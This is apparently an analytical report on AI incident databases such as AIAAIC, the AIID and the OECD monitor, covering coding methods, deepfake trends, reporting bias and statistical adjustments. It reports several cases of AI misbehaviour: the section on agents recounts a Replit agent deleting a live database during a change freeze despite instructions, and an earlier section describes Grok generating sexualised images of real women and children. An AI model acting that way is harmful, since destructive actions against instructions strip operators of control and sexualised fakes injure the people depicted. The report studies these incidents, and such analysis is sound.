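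Two researchers coded the incidents. Each first read the same 33 randomly chosen reports line by line to draw up categories. Each week for the next five weeks, they independently coded a shared set of 33 or 34 reports, then met to settle disagreements and refine the categories. They recorded what happened, what caused it, who was responsible, who disclosed it and what followed.

The commonest type was non-consensual imagery, impersonation and other fake content, with 78 incidents, or 39 per cent. The researchers also sorted incidents by the stage of the AI system's life at which the problem arose:

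| Stage | Incidents | Share of 202 | Commonest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 | 14% | Reusing personal data to train models (28) |
| Deployment | 62 | 31% | Reusing personal data to run AI features (32) |
| Application | 124 | 61% | Fake or non-consensual content (78) |
| User communication | 10 | 5% | Public figures or bodies spreading misleading AI content (8) |

The individual types are more informative than the stages. The stages add up to 225 because some incidents belong to more than one, and the difference between deployment and application is small. Copilot's accusations against Bernklau, for example, count under deployment because the system behaved in a way its developer did not intend, but they came to light when someone used the chatbot for an ordinary task.

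Deepfakes posed a risk to military, judicial or political affairs in 31 incidents. One involved a fake of the Philippine president apparently ordering an attack on China. All seven incidents that combined non-consensual imagery with harassment targeted children.

The training incidents resemble the Midjourney dispute but mostly concern personal data. Several social media companies trained models on their users' profiles without proper consent. Six of the 28 cases involved manipulative design, such as opting people in automatically.

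Older kinds of controversy continued in the same two years. The researchers classified 17 incidents as the use of unlawful or otherwise problematic AI tools, including some in which government agencies monitored citizens or tracked homeless people. In another incident, a facial recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter, and the shop told her to leave even after she showed three forms of photo identification.

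The sample covers only entries with a privacy or ethics label, which is a larger problem than the researchers suggest. They checked 20 reports with neither label, and 12 met their definitions. They excluded these 12 because they showed the same patterns as the labelled cases. This is a good reason to trust the list of types, but it does not show how common each type is.

If 12 in 20 of all the unlabelled reports qualified, that would add about 250 cases, more than the whole sample. Twenty reports are few to extrapolate from, but the true number is very unlikely to be negligible. Some of the missing cases could be scams or copyright disputes that editors filed under other topics. The 39 per cent therefore applies only to the labelled entries, and the share across the whole repository could be noticeably higher or lower.

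The figure is still striking next to the privacy cases that Lee and colleagues coded up to August 2023, at most 9 per cent of which involved distortion or generated exposure. The two studies used different labels and categories, so the difference between their figures cannot be treated as a growth rate.

### What changed in kind

The older controversies were mostly about systems that institutions ran, whereas the user of a deepfake tool is often a private individual whom nobody can identify. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* attributes 44 of its 78 incidents of fake content to malicious people.

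Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They combined the AIAAIC Repository with the AI Incident Database and manually identified 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them (40 per cent), more than any other failure, and was the most common failure for images, video and audio. Hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, contributed to 56 incidents and occurred mainly in text.

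Anonymous culprits are typical of deepfakes but not of generative AI as a whole, and companies and public bodies still appear in the newer entries. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, 117 of the 202 incidents (58 per cent) had an organisational cause, most often a failure to obtain consent or to be open about what a system did. The researchers held AI developers and their partners responsible in 67 incidents and malicious people in 51.

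The developer can also be hard to identify. In the Zelenskyy case, Michigan Public could not say who had made the video or what software they had used. Open-source models make identification harder because anyone can download and modify them. Li and colleagues found that all the nudification tools they could identify used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. One company may release the model, someone else may turn it into an app, and a pupil may use the app on a classmate. Each of them can blame the others, and anyone filling in a repository's single developer column has to choose between the company that released the model and the maker of the app.

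Li and colleagues also found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. In an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, Velázquez and colleagues found that most of the victims had interacted directly with the system and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to real differences between generative AI and older AI.

The difference in malice is convincing, but the difference in victims is less so, because the Gangs Violence Matrix and Clearview AI also affected people who had never used them. The studies may have defined "interacting" differently, and they used different methods, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents and Li and colleagues classified them themselves. The Character.AI case differs more from the older cases than the deepfakes do, because the person harmed had chosen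 to use the product and kept returning to it.

People also expose public fakes much faster. Officials denied the Pentagon explosion the same morning, whereas the older systems often ran for years before being exposed. A deepfake has to reach an audience to have any effect, and some of that audience will complain or check. Chatbot conversations are private, so harm from them can stay hidden for longer. Garcia filed her lawsuit about eight months after her son's death.

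### Grok and other recent cases

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of women and, in some cases, children so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the altered images as public replies, where the people pictured and their followers could see them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then announced tighter restrictions on editing photos of real people.

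The victims were bystanders, as in Almendralejo, and individual users made the requests, but this time the developer was known. xAI owned both the chatbot that made the images and the network that displayed them, so it could have stopped the abuse at either point. The episode is closer to the Clearview dispute in that regulators had an identifiable company to pursue.

The AIAAIC Repository probably has an entry on Grok's images, though this is unconfirmed. Its editors may list the regulators' actions as separate entries, as the AI Incident Database did with Clearview.

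No published study seems to have coded the repository's 2026 entries yet, but other trackers continue to record deepfakes. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the AI Incident Database's review of November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton (2026) began with fraud and called deepfakes a "default business model" for it. In March 2026 Spanish authorities were investigating fake nude images of at least 18 girls at a school in Almería, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026). The images were made with ClothOff, the app that pupils in Almendralejo had used in 2023.

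## Whether the harms changed or only the reporting

Generative AI seems to account for a much larger share of the repository's recent entries than of its older ones. One explanation is that it now does more harm. Faking a nude photo or cloning a voice once took skill and time, but now a pupil with a phone can do it in minutes. Chatbots that few people had used in 2021 now hold long private conversations with teenagers, so even a rare failure will hurt somebody.

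Journalists, submitters and editors may instead be noticing different harms. After ChatGPT's release, almost every newsroom covered AI. A reporter who would once have written up an ordinary phone scam may now ask whether software cloned the voice. The tenth wrongful arrest after a face match is less newsworthy than the first. Submitters read these stories, and editors with limited time choose among the submissions. Entries about facial recognition could therefore become rarer even if the technology did as much harm as before.

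The harms and the reporting have probably both changed, and the 2023 AI Index cited wider use and greater awareness as explanations. Counts depend on use as well as reporting, so chatbots could become safer per conversation and still cause more deaths if people use them more. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that raw counts will probably lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common.

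### Share and count

A technology's share of entries can fall while its count rises. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Facial recognition | Everything else | Total | Facial recognition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 150 | 200 | 25% |
| Second year | 60 | 340 | 400 | 15% |

The number of entries about facial recognition rose by ten, even though their share of the repository fell by ten percentage points. The falling share doesn't by itself show that the problem is going away.

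The table does not show why the other entries more than doubled. Harmful events may have more than doubled too. But the table would look the same if 1,700 such events happened in each year and the share the editors recorded rose from 9 per cent to 20 per cent.

Reporting delays also distort each category's share of incidents. Abraham and colleagues found that autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. Deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported after an average of 17 days, and half were reported within a day. Facial recognition cases can take years to appear. In mid-2026, for example, the AIID added a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Deepfakes will therefore appear to make up a larger share of recent incidents than they do once the slower cases are added.

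### Trends in other collections

Nobody has published a count of the AIAAIC Repository's entries by technology and year, so any test has to use other collections, such as the AIID. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article (Booth, 2026), reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the AIID's most frequently cited systems before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022.

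The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the AIID's incidents. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of those incidents. The share of incidents that people caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. This shift from malfunction towards misuse began before ChatGPT's release, although a falling share does not mean systems fail less often.

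The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still describes the trends as indicative. The smaller trends do look unreliable. The tracker lists false or misleading information among the categories whose share has clearly grown since 2022, but Booth, apparently using the same tracker, reports that AI-generated misinformation decreased in 2025.

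The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can be used to compare AI incidents with AI news as a whole. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, an OECD conference talk from January 2026, reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable relative to all AI events in the news. The monitor now reports that they have fallen as a share of AI news.

This fits the view that much of the growth comes from journalists writing more about AI. It is weaker evidence that AI has become less harmful, because more stories about investment and new products would also lower the share. The monitor also has a loose standard for what it counts. In November 2026 it held about 19,300 incidents and hazards, including, as a hazard, a dispute between SpaceX and its creditors over sending AI chips into orbit.

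The mix of topics within that coverage has changed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes. Some themes have a growing share of coverage, some have a declining share, and others come and go. General excitement about AI would not by itself produce this pattern, but excitement about generative AI in particular could.

Some of the best evidence that harm itself has changed comes from sources other than entry counts. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the episode at the start of 2026. Media interest in AI cannot explain the production of those images, and a count of incidents would understate the growth in harm.

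### Adjusting deepfake counts for attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to separate harm from attention statistically, using 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID dated March 2017 to September 2025. Monthly counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, as they would if publicity after ChatGPT had driven them.

The researchers first raised the counts for the last four months to allow for late reports. They then fitted a formula for the number of incidents to expect each month:

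log(expected incidents) = constant + a × time + b × time² + c × media attention + log(tool availability)

The researchers measured media attention by the worldwide volume of Google searches for "deepfake". They measured tool availability by the stars given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each star every two years. In their formula, they assumed that doubling the availability of tools doubles the number of incidents, other things being equal.

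The log of the actual incident count minus the log of the expected count measures how far the actual count departed from the expected one. An algorithm searched for dates when the average of this difference shifted and found a lasting rise from March 2022, the month of the Zelenskyy video and eight months before ChatGPT's release. If that date is right, publicity about ChatGPT may have amplified the rise in deepfakes but cannot have started it.

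The date of the break depends on very little data. Abraham and colleagues also divided the same series more finely, and put the average at 0.7 incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, or about ten incidents in 15 months. A few more or fewer incidents could easily have moved the break.

Other reasonable settings change the date of the break. It falls in February 2022 if the stars lose their weight faster, and in September 2021 in a rerun with the original two-year half-life. With the finer division, the main jump comes in January 2023, close to the surge in the raw counts. All these versions show a rise, but the last puts it after ChatGPT's release.

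The adjustments are rough. A GitHub star is more like a bookmark than a record of use, and the index leaves out commercial apps such as ClothOff. Google searches measure the public's curiosity, not the attention of journalists or database editors. Searches also rise when a deepfake becomes famous, so correcting for them may remove some real harm from the signal. A typical rise in searches was associated with 88 per cent more incidents, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). The time terms in the formula also absorb part of the growth, so the signal measures departures from a smooth curve, not the full increase in harm.

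Abraham and colleagues connect the March 2022 break with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. The connection is doubtful, since both programs seem to have come out in 2023.

The choice of index matters even more for the latest data. From February to September 2025 there were about 13 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the series, yet in the finer division the adjusted signal fell almost to its long-run average, because the supply of tools, as measured by stars, had grown about as fast as the incidents. Taken at face value, this means that deepfakes are doing more harm because more people can make them, not because each tool has become more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk has returned to normal or the index has just grown faster than the incidents.

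The researchers could check the AIID against better data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The AIID's monthly incidents correlated only weakly with these reports, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Months fell into the same phase of risk in both sources only slightly more often than they would by chance.

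In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars reportedly dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the AIID's signal for autonomous vehicles rose because the press was covering the company. No authority keeps a comparable record of deepfakes, so nobody can check the March 2022 date the same way.

### The trend in incidents involving children

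The study of 1,331 incidents involving children covers more kinds of technology. Jiao and colleagues found few incidents a year through the mid-2010s, a sharp rise from about 2020 and a faster one after 2022. Malicious use grew quickly from the early 2020s, which they describe as consistent with the growing visibility of deepfake sexual abuse, grooming and impersonation. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents, a third of the total.

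The rise from 2020 is hard to attribute to ChatGPT or the publicity around it. The OECD's monitor, which collects news automatically, supplied 1,143 of the incidents (86 per cent), so the trend largely reflects that collection and is weak evidence about the AIAAIC Repository.

Jiao and colleagues caution that their ranking of harms reflects what appears in public reports. Sexual images of a classmate cause an immediate scandal, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce anything a newspaper could cover. The shift towards deepfakes may therefore partly reflect which generative AI harms are easiest to see.

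### Why agreement between databases is weak confirmation

These collections show broadly similar trends, but they are far from independent. The MIT tracker reclassifies the AIID's incidents, and Jiao and colleagues combined three databases. AIID contributors told Mengesha and colleagues that most of them find cases by reading an article, which they then submit. The OECD's monitor processes news feeds, and AIAAIC's editors also rely heavily on the press. If newspapers cover predictive policing less, all of these databases will show a decline, however many people the software affects.

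The shared news sources also miss the same kinds of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about them, notes that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Reporters are much less likely to write about a small welfare office that uses an obscure scoring tool than about OpenAI.

Editors also bias the record through their choice of where to search. Atherton, who edits the AIID, wrote in its review of May to July 2026 that reports of fake election videos in Kosovo had prompted a search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added in those three months concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the 25 that Atherton grouped under political influence. The search preserved cases that foreign media had missed, but it would also account for most of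 the rise in political deepfakes on a chart of those additions.

The databases can also influence news coverage. Abraham and colleagues note that the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on "an industrial scale" four days after Atherton made the "default business model" remark in an AIID review. Such coverage encourages more reporters to look for deepfake scams, and their articles can be added to the databases as new incidents. In its next review, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that the prominence of these scams in the news affects what it collects.

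The net direction of the bias is uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurance, argues that public attention inflates the AIID's numbers while familiarity reduces them, because routine failures stop being news. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The judgement fits facial recognition well, because the technology is old enough to have become routine and wrongful arrests continue.

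### A change of source under the same title

The AI Index's switch from the AIAAIC Repository to the AIID can also mislead readers who compare its figures over time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The AIID's editors review each submission against a threshold for AI involvement, so its scope is narrower than the AIAAIC Repository's.

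Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) keeps the old wording in its title despite the switch. The AI Index's chart, which appears in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, has the more accurate title "Number of reported AI incidents".

The difference is large enough to reverse a trend. The older chart showed 260 cases for 2021, while the AIID had fewer than 100 for that year. Combining the old figure for 2021 with the new one for 2024 would show a fall from 260 to 233, even though the AIID's annual count more than doubled over those years. Citations of the chart should give the database and the download date, since Our World in Data also warns that the numbers for past years change.

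### AI agents

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as running code, sending email or spending money. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave the system alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among its 487 records.

An AIAAIC entry on the Replit case could give the sector, the harm and the companies involved, and describe the rest in prose. Kumar and colleagues found that neither the repository nor the OECD's monitor explicitly requires details of how an agent failed. Their registry has fields for the agent's tools, its level of autonomy, what set off the failure and whether it got past a safeguard. It also records whether the agent acted by itself or a person acted on its output. These fields distinguish an agent that a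 hacker hijacked from one that failed unprovoked, which happened in 92 of the records.

A single label for autonomy is too coarse to separate very different systems. The OECD gives the same rating, "high-action autonomy", to YouTube's video recommendations and to a group of more than 30 agents that reportedly broke into a company and installed ransomware in 14 minutes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes part of the problem to databases' reliance on news, which mostly provides high-level information. Developers can collect much more detailed data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse it unless the company shares it.

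Many agent failures may never reach the repository. In the registry, 285 of the 487 records are vulnerabilities researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and only five of these caused actual harm. Such findings often appear in security advisories, which attract less press coverage than a fake video of a president. Even the AIID, which has a group for agents and cybersecurity, put only 11 of its 148 additions from May to July 2026 in that group.

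*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that classifying incidents by technology soon leaves new systems under "other", as happened to Midjourney in 2022. AIAAIC's editors could add a label for agents, but unless they also relabelled old entries, agents would appear to have started causing harm in the year the label was added.
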